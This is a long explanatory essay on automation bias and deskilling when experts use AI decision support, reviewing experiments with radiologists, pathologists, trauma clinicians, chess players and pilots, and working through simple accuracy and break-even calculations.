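Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) report an experiment resembling the trainee's case in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*. They asked 291 people to predict a simulated market from four imperfect cues. About half also saw a machine prediction that was right roughly 85% of the time, but it was removed without warning halfway through. After its removal, this group chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for those who had never had it, and the gap narrowed with practice. Everyone was paid for good decisions and had been told that working out the pattern would pay, so a lack of incentive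 is a poor explanation for the gap.

This fits the rule fairly well, except that participants who saw the machine make a mistake in the first round later did about as well as those who had never used it. A single error would barely change the weights in the example, so it seems more likely that these participants relied on the machine less and thought harder about the cues. There were only about 18 of them, so this is weak evidence at best.

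### When advice pays for itself

Advice can weaken a skill and still be worth having. Another illustration with made-up numbers shows what this depends on. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the person's accuracy when the advice is right, and *w* the person's accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

aided accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time unaided, 95% of the time with right advice and 45% of the time with wrong advice. The formula becomes 0.45 + 0.5*a*, so advice helps only if the AI is right more than 70% of the time. Macnamara and colleagues cite a similar threshold from reviews of research on automation under high workload, but the threshold is not a constant. If the doctor caught more of the system's mistakes and *w* were 0.65, it would be 50%.

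When the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor with advice is also right 90% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, the doctor would do better to follow it blindly. For example, when the AI is right 98% of the time, the doctor with advice is right only 94% of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the same pattern in research on highly reliable aids, where people do better with the aid than alone, but worse than if they depended on it completely.

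Suppose aided accuracy is 0.90 and deskilling lowers the doctor's unaided accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74 after a year. If the system is available in a share *v* of cases, overall accuracy is 0.90*v* + 0.74(1 − *v*). This exceeds the original 0.80 only if *v* is more than 0.06 ÷ 0.16, or 37.5%.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that the cases without the system are no harder than the others, and that the doctor's loss of skill does not reduce aided accuracy. All three assumptions are doubtful. If *w* fell from 0.45 to 0.35 because the doctor caught fewer mistakes, aided accuracy would be 0.89 and the system would have to be available 40% of the time. The first two assumptions can affect the result more than the third.

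| | Aided accuracy | Unaided accuracy after a year | Availability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.90 | 0.74 | 37.5% |
| Errors cost three times as much when the system is off | 0.90 | 0.74 | 64% |
| AI accuracy rises to 98% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 30% |
| AI accuracy rises to 98% and the doctor loses more skill | 0.94 | 0.65 | 52% |

A more accurate AI increases the net benefit of advice if the loss of skill stays the same. But people may check a more accurate system less and practise less, and the AI may then have to be available more of the time for its benefits to offset the lost skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI assistance and skill development as substitutes. In its model, more assistance can reduce productivity in the long run even if the AI is perfectly reliable, because the loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain.

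Singh and colleagues distinguish the quality of an AI system's work when it functions from how often it functions. In their model, workers build skill best with a system that occasionally fails, because one that never fails gives them no reason to stay prepared. They also describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping people vigilant becomes so expensive as AI improves that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

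Most hospital software is available far more than half the time, so judged by average accuracy alone, it would pass every row of the table. In the original example, if the system worked in 99% of cases, errors in the remaining 1% would have to be 165 times as harmful as ordinary ones to cancel the benefit. That is conceivable for a fire commander who loses a crew, but it is a demanding condition. It is harder to count the cases in which the system is running but the situation is outside its competence, such as a new virus. The doctor then needs the old skill as much as during an outage, but there is no blank screen to show that the system can't help.

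## Experiments with wrong advice and time limits

The formula for aided accuracy depends heavily on *w*, how often an expert is right when the advice is wrong. Hospital software rarely fails often or obviously enough for anyone to measure *w* on the wards, so researchers give doctors a set of cases in which some of the advice is wrong and count the mistakes.

### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) added a time limit. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and 15 with more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in each of 20 images of stained tumour tissue. Pathologists routinely do this by eye because counting the cells takes too long. If they overestimate, the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative.

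The participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI, a working cell-detection program, on only one of the three image collections in the test. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

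The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, about 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed a wrong AI prediction to the wrong side of that threshold. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong alone followed a correct prediction to the correct side. Following the AI across the threshold therefore lost participants slightly more right answers than it gained them, even though their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

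The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But 7% is probably too high as a measure of the advice's effect, because some of the 38 might have gone wrong anyway. Someone who says 22% today may say 28% in two weeks without any advice, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

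### How far people move towards advice

Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far it shifts a person's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the person, but does not measure whether the influence was good. If the true figure is 22%, this pathologist has crossed the 25% line and made an error. If it is 35%, the same change has corrected an error.

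Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that stays between 0 and 1, but it counts any movement as reliance. If the pathologist had moved away from the AI's prediction, from 20% to 10%, the original formula would give −0.5 and the variant 0.25. As a check, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the final estimates from the initial estimates and the AI's predictions. The initial estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44. In most experiments on advice, people move only about 30% of the way toward the advice, although general practitioners judging cancer risk gave an algorithm a weight of about 0.54.

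The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect. But averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, and the AI was about as good as the participants. Its prediction was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. Participants gave it a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, but they still moved almost a third of the way towards predictions worse than their own first estimates. The lack of a second unaided round matters here too, because an unusually bad first guess tends to be followed by a better one, whatever the AI predicts.

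More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with less than 5 years and people with more than 15. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### What the time limit changed

| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
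| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The time limit increased reliance on the AI but did not make participants abandon right answers more often. When they did abandon one, their final answers were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without the limit. Each condition had 19 such cases, and the errors varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

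The time limit added 1.7 points to people's average error when they worked alone, but only 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference between these increases was far from statistically significant, so it is at best weak evidence that the AI also reduced the effect of the time limit. Such a reduction is plausible, since a time limit doesn't make the AI's predictions worse.

It would be easy to read the rise in reliance as a failure of judgement under stress. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is:

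(person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

Suppose the AI's typical error is 13.55 points, the same as that of an unhurried participant. Then the best weight to put on the AI's advice is 0.50 without a time limit. With the limit, the person's error rises to 15.29 and the best weight becomes 0.56. Participants' measured reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The scales for weight and reliance differ slightly and the AI's error is an assumption, but relying slightly more on the AI may have been the right response to having less time. The danger is that a hurried expert has less chance of noticing when the AI is badly wrong.

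An earlier pair of experiments with members of the public found a clearer drawback to AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. In the second experiment, with 316 participants, some people saw the AI's recommendation straight away and others only after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, those who saw it straight away answered faster but followed wrong recommendations more than the other groups did. This pattern did not appear without time pressure.

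In the first experiment, 159 participants worked in five-minute blocks, some with a timer and some without. After working with the timer, people kept behaving in much the same way when it was removed. If doctors do the same, they could start relying on advice during a frantic shift and continue during a quiet one. But the alien tasks were logic puzzles that anyone could solve by following the rules, so the participants had no expertise for the AI to displace.

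Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and another in which it made them rely on it less. The results may differ partly because reading advice also takes time. A doctor can take in a number beside an image quickly, but a hurried doctor might skip a paragraph of reasoning before anything else.

### Mammograms with the wrong label

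The experiment cited most often to show the influence of wrong advice had no time limit. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

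| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large gaps are between ratings made with right advice and ratings made with wrong advice. The radiologists never graded the mammograms without the system, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that correct ratings "fell from" 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. That wording makes it easy to mistake 79.7% for their unaided performance, when it is their performance with right advice.

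The harm from wrong advice could be much smaller than the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of these mammograms correctly by themselves, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder, wrong advice lowered it by less than that. Very experienced radiologists graded 45.5% correctly with wrong advice, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. This could be because they resist wrong advice better or just because they grade difficult mammograms better.

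A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans carried false AI marks on normal vessels that look a little like an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 of these as unremarkable, but with it they rated only 7 of 30 that way. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

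With only 30 readings per group, the last result doesn't prove that false marks never mislead very experienced readers. But it tests displacement better than the mammogram figures do, and it suggests that false marks mainly mislead people who are still learning what an aneurysm looks like.

### Cancers the software missed

Experience may protect less against omission errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast-screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy women's mammograms. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when working alone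 and 39% when using the AI.

This comparison is with unaided reading of the same images, so it is much stronger evidence that advice displaced the readers' own judgement. An experienced reader can reject a false mark because it contradicts something they know. When a mark is missing, the reader has no claim to check against that knowledge and has to suspect a problem unprompted.

The eye-tracking results only weakly support the idea that advice narrows the search for cues. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had caught alone. Some readers may have looked at a tumour, seen that the AI had not marked it, and decided it was not cancer.

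When the AI wrongly marked healthy cases, the readers did not raise more false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks. Six of the ten readers wrongly found it suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The marks had low scores, from 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

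So the readers became less suspicious of both cancers and healthy tissue when they had the AI. This may be partly because test conditions had made them too suspicious to begin with. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares the results of a reader study of 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with the results for the same mammograms in ordinary screening.

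| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% |

Readers who expect cancer find more of it and raise far more false alarms. The AI's developers had tuned it to behave like a radiologist in ordinary screening, and it moved readers partway back toward that behavior. A similar shift probably accounts for some of the fall from 71% to 39%. But the readers' losses on the cancers the AI missed were larger than their gains on the healthy cases, so the AI's failure to flag those cancers may also have done real damage.

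Software can also direct attention well. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). With the AI's marks as cues, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately overall and spent longer looking at areas with real lesions, but their reading time did not measurably change.

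### Trained doctors and human advisors

Telling doctors that AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to protect them from its wrong advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

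Doctors who received recommendations without inserted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received wrong advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

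This trial also used good advice as the comparison, so it cannot show how the doctors would have done with no advice. Sánchez points out that it had no untrained group either. The training may have prevented many errors, even though the doctors still made these.

Other research is more reassuring about experienced doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. The explanation in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. This fits the aneurysm readers, and would also explain why experts lose their advantage when a case gives them no clear first impression or when the software flags nothing for them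 to check.

People may be vulnerable to advice in general, not just from AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

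The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were just as likely to make errors when using it. So if a survey shows that a hospital's staff are sceptical of its software, the hospital can't conclude that they avoid following its mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for a second opinion. Software can show its advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion. Even if wrong advice from an AI is no more persuasive than the same advice from a person, doctors may receive far more of it from an AI, and receive it earlier.

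Individuals also differed widely. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, and almost the same share gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Because each person saw only two wrong suggestions, some will have ended up in these groups by chance. But Swaroop and colleagues could predict people's over-reliance on the AI in the second half of a session from their behavior in the first half, so part of the difference between people is probably stable.

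### The effort of weighing advice

It takes effort for an expert to evaluate advice instead of just copying it. In the British eye-tracking study, mammogram readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases without AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, AuntMinnie reports. Nine extra seconds is a modest delay in screening, but it would be serious for someone running a resuscitation.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested what happens when an AI advisor sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, giving their own answer before seeing any advice. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. For the other, it withheld advice on two of the middle four. The researchers told this second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but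 they had actually chosen the two decisions at random. The AI's recommendations were always sound.

On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, participants who rated themselves as financially expert accepted 38.2% of recommendations from the AI that always advised and 53.3% from the one that sometimes gave no advice. They also reported less mental effort with the selective AI (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). Participants who did not consider themselves expert accepted slightly fewer recommendations from the selective AI (68.1%, compared with 73.4%).

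The selective advisor's silence seems to have kept experts from tiring of its advice. When self-rated experts had given a wrong first answer, those with the constant advisor accepted its correction 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later on. Acceptance rose from 61% to 67% among those with the selective advisor. These changes took about 15 minutes, and none of the advice was bad. A doctor who has learned to dismiss constant suggestions won't let them replace her own judgment, but she won't benefit from an important one either.

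Reduced mental effort explains little of the result. In the researchers' analysis, it raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points out of a difference of 15. The constant advisor also twice recommended an alternative that was no better than a good first answer, which could irritate anyone. The "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated themselves highest, so the group was defined by confidence. The experiment is a reason to study alert fatigue in real professionals, but it is weak evidence about how alert fatigue works.

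### From the test session to the ward

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set, and inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly overall. If the advice had been wrong 2% of the time and they had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, they would have graded about 78% correctly.

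Participants might respond differently if errors were rare. People tend to become more careful with a system after catching its mistakes, but they have little reason to if they see an error only once a month. Frequent errors in an experiment therefore exaggerate the total harm but could understate how completely a rare error fools an expert. A harder test would plant a single wrong suggestion after several hundred right ones, but it would cost much more because each participant would contribute only one informative answer.

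Large trials of actual screening show that people can be vulnerable to an AI's mistakes and still do better with it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common with AI support.

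Nobody in the experiments could hurt a patient. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have worked less carefully than they do in their usual laboratory work. But volunteers who know they are being tested may also be more alert than usual, like the readers who reported cancer too often when half the cases had it. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, so the percentages could be higher or lower in real work.

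The sessions were also short, and the researchers measured the effect of the advice while participants could still see it. The breast-screening readers who caught 39% of the missed cancers with the AI had caught 71% of the same cancers six weeks earlier, so they had the skill but did not use it. They might have caught 71% again the next day without the AI.

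## Experiments that vary what the system tells the expert

The breast-screening readers might have kept using their own skill if the advice had come in another form. Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that, under time pressure, help in understanding the situation would work better than a list of options. Some recent experiments come close to testing this by giving some people information and others a recommended action.

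### Two minutes to decide on a transfusion

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* comes the closest of these experiments to a real emergency. The researchers recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians, 22 of them still in training, from six American hospital systems. Each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings in about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to answer. For each case, the researchers scored their decisions on whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

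Participants had no AI support in three of the cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice announced them, marked the abnormal ones and showed which vital signs were getting worse. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision once the voice had finished. Each participant received 12 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

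With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.8 times the odds without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.21 to 2.70. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval of 0.79 to 1.98 is consistent with no effect. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, with odds 1.44 times as high for recommendations and an interval from 0.96 to 2.14. So although these results look bad for Klein's prediction, it isn't clear that the recommendations were what helped.

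The timing of the answers adds to the doubt.

| Share of final answers that were right | No AI | Information | Information and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled while the voice was speaking | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Settled afterwards | 55% | 65% | 68% |

Early answers differed by nine percentage points between the two displays, even though the displays were identical until the voice stopped. Part of the difference comes from how the answers were sorted, because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation moved out of the first row. But participants made only 16 such corrections in 408 decisions, so chance or differences between the cases probably contributed too.

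In a third of the decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In most of the rest, they had already chosen an answer by then. They switched to the right answer in 15 of the 66 decisions where they had been wrong and the recommendation was right, and gave up a right answer in only 2 of the 31 where the recommendation was wrong. Wrong recommendations misled these clinicians much less often than they misled the mammogram readers, but right recommendations usually failed to correct them.

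Participants had made about half of their initial choices after the ambulance report and first vital signs, before hearing the examination findings. This is roughly what the recognition-primed model would predict. When they received the recommendation, they had therefore already formed an assessment, which protected them from bad advice but also made them slow to accept good advice. An earlier recommendation would have had more influence, but the software would have had less information to base it on.

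The researchers found no difference in how long people took to decide, and participants ran out of time in only 8 of the 816 decisions. These results are reassuring, but an experiment this small could easily miss a delay of a few seconds.

### Why the clinicians disagreed

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve had ignored them. An emergency physician liked being made to stop and think, even when the AI was wrong. A surgeon called the same experience "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. The surgeon trusted colleagues because of their training, and knew nothing comparable about the software. Others thought the recommendations lacked nuance.

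Participants also worried that overruling the system could make their team distrust them or cause legal trouble. A surgical resident said that going against the AI in a real emergency might be frightening, because they assumed it had learned from the best standard. If so, a resident may treat a recommendation as an order when an experienced surgeon would treat it as a second opinion.

The information display caused less concern. One resident expected it to be "pretty objective", though another pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding. Before designing the displays, the researchers had surveyed 19 doctors. Seventeen wanted to see the recommended treatment, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed. Without knowing how often a system is right, a doctor has little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

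### Telling a chess player when to think

Software can also flag a decision as important without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, an experiment in which about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it indicated only that the moment was critical (an attention signal). In the rest, they had no help.

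*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' article for INSEAD Knowledge, reports that both signals improved play overall. Action signals, which showed players the answer, led to better moves at the critical moments, but afterwards, without help, players made more mistakes and took longer. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the immediate move by less, but the moves that followed were also stronger. For expert players, attention signals provided more than 70% of the benefit of action signals.

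Much of what the experts lacked was knowing when to slow down. Once they knew, they could often find a good move themselves. Because they had found it themselves, they presumably had some idea of what to play next, which a player who copies a move may not have.

I don't expect the 70% to carry over to a fire. A chess player can see the whole board, but a commander who receives the same alert may still not know what is happening in the basement. The tool was also extremely accurate, and software that sent alerts at the wrong moments would waste the commander's attention. Even a signal that appears at every critical moment has a drawback, because the player can infer from its absence that nothing important is happening. The mammogram readers may have interpreted unmarked images this way.

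Showing people where to look can be harder than telling them when to look. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), 40 fairly strong players solved 15 chess puzzles, some with the supposedly important pieces highlighted. One highlighting method often confused players by marking several pieces unrelated to the tactic. Another marked very few pieces and was only slightly better than no highlights. The paper's own method, designed to highlight pieces both specific and relevant to the move, helped most.

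### Moves that a player can follow up

Players could do worse after copying a move because they have stopped calculating or because the move has led to a position they can't handle. One anonymous participant admitted to the first. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tackled the second. A chess engine chooses its move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. If the software can help only once, they argue, it should instead choose the move with the largest value of:

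benefit = expected score if the player makes this move and continues alone − expected score without help

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a club player would score 0.50 points on average from the current position, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The engine's top-ranked move would be worth 0.95 with perfect play afterwards, but only 0.55 if this player continues the game. A simpler move would be worth 0.80 with perfect play and 0.65 with this player. The engine recommends the first move, which raises the player's average score by 0.05, while the formula selects the second, which raises it by 0.15.

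To estimate such scores, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games between players of widely varying strength. They tested the method with 20 players over 600 games. It significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players and did as well as the engine's moves for high-skill players. This suggests that unfamiliar positions are part of the reason people play badly after advice, at least for weaker players. If they played badly only because they had stopped thinking, choosing a different move for them should make little difference.

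The lieutenant at the highway sign had also considered his crew's abilities when he chose. An AI advisor makes the same mistake as the engine if it recommends the textbook treatment to a small hospital that lacks the staff at night to manage the complications. Having the advisor account for users' abilities fixes this but leaves even more of the thinking to the software, which then judges both the situation and the abilities of the person it is advising.

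### Pilots choosing where to land

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared several forms of help for pilots in a flight simulator. The 32 participants were professional pilots with a median of 2,500 flying hours. In each of three scenarios, something went wrong and the pilot had to choose another airport. Every pilot had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, showing runways, weather, distance and remaining fuel. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight.

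One group had only the plain table, which they could open when the emergency began. A second group also received up to three recommended airports. A third group could use the table during normal flight, with yellow and red highlights on possible problems such as strong crosswind. They kept the highlights in the emergency but got no recommendations. The fourth group had the highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

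In the hardest test, a power cut closed the airport in Hamburg, the flight's destination. The software recommended Hanover, a sensible alternative except that the other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too. The system did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after an engine failure |
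|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | (comparison group) |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Highlights throughout | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The difference between one pilot and six is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Two pilots in the recommendations group did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. This is good evidence that a recommendation can stop an expert from considering something the software has left out.

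The experiment is much weaker evidence that highlights are safer than recommendations. If both were equally misleading, a gap at least as large as the one between four pilots and six would appear by chance about three times in ten. The plain table, which also gives information rather than a recommendation, did best. In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's main value was a quick overview of facts they normally have to collect from several places. So the case for information over recommendations is strongest when the software gathers the facts and leaves the pilot to judge their importance.

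In another scenario, researchers without a plain-table group could easily have mistaken agreement with the software for its influence. A passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and the system favoured Casablanca. Four pilots consulted beforehand expected to go to Faro or back to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots in the plain-table group chose it too, because it was about ten minutes closer.

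### What it costs in seconds

Pilots with highlights decided no more slowly than those with recommendations, although the researchers had shared the common assumption that information takes longer to use. After the engine failure, both groups decided faster than pilots with the plain table, although the 85 seconds saved by recommendations fell just short of statistical significance. When the passenger fell ill, pilots who had highlights followed by recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those who had recommendations alone (p = 0.07). The groups took about equally long when Hamburg closed, when there was no hurry.

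Many of the pilots who saw highlights during normal flight had already worked out where they would go if something urgent happened. When the system then recommended Casablanca, it confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without that preparation had to check it first, and a recommendation saves little time if the person responsible has to reconstruct the reasons for it.

The time saving doesn't account for earlier preparation, because the clock started only when a pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode. This matters little in a quiet cockpit, where pilots have time to prepare. But a trauma team may have only a few minutes between the ambulance crew's call and the patient's arrival, and a fire crew has only the drive. Preparation also helped less when the emergency wasn't the one pilots had prepared for. Those who had planned for an urgent landing had little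 use for that plan when Hamburg closed, and others spent several minutes securing a failed engine, by which time they were no longer where their plan had assumed they would be.

An attention signal is useless in some emergencies because people need to act before they could work out an answer. In their article for INSEAD Knowledge, the chess researchers give the example of a system that tells pilots how to change course to avoid a collision.

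A rough calculation shows how accuracy and time trade off. The imaginary doctor from earlier is right 95% of the time with right advice and 45% with wrong advice. Suppose she is right 86% of the time with a good information display. Recommendations then do better on average if the software is right more than 82% of the time. If reading the information takes 20 seconds longer and each second of delay lowers her accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold falls to 78%. Many systems would meet either threshold, but on the cases the software gets wrong, the doctor would still do worse with recommendations than with the information display.

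### Information can carry a suggestion

Highlights affected the pilots' judgement even when the pilots disagreed with them. Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover, had a slightly wet runway, which the system marked in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway with a short comment or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, although they considered the runway safe. One said that the marking made Hanover look more attractive.

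In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 intensive-care fellows, doctors who have finished their general training and are starting to make decisions on their own, thought aloud about four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each fellow had one of several AI displays for three of the patients and no AI for the fourth. The displays combined different kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case, risk estimates, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and recommended treatments.

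Mentioning a treatment could be enough to make doctors consider it. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered starting diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 went on to give them. One said the idea probably wouldn't have come up otherwise unless the patient's breathing had got worse. It is hard to say whether the suggestion helped, because doctors can reasonably disagree about such cases.

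Information about colleagues' choices was also persuasive. One fellow planned to stop fluids and give diuretics, but started looking for another plan after seeing that almost nobody had done this for similar patients. That may be wise if the other doctors were right, but they may have been repeating a habit, and the fellow can't tell which from the display.

Other information prompted the doctors to investigate further. For a woman in her sixties, one display flagged a history of heart-valve disease as unusual. The flag was a reason to be careful with fluids, but according to her notes, a recent scan had found no valve problem. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag searched for further signs of heart trouble, then concluded that the old problem had resolved and that she could take more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. The software pointed to a cue,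 and the doctors did the situation assessment themselves, reaching the opposite conclusion from the one the flag suggested.

The researchers saw no effect from displaying how a patient was typical. That makes sense if experts already recognise the usual pattern and mainly need help noticing what doesn't fit.

Recommendations sometimes provoked thought as well. The software suggested that another patient would do best without drugs to raise her blood pressure. One fellow disagreed, worked out why she needed them, and arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease. So a recommendation doesn't have to end a doctor's reasoning, at least when the doctor has time to question it. The fellows had both the time and a reason to do so, because they were preparing for an imaginary morning round and explaining their thinking to researchers. Only five or six of them saw each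 display for a given patient, so the study is better evidence of how information can enter a decision than of how often it does.

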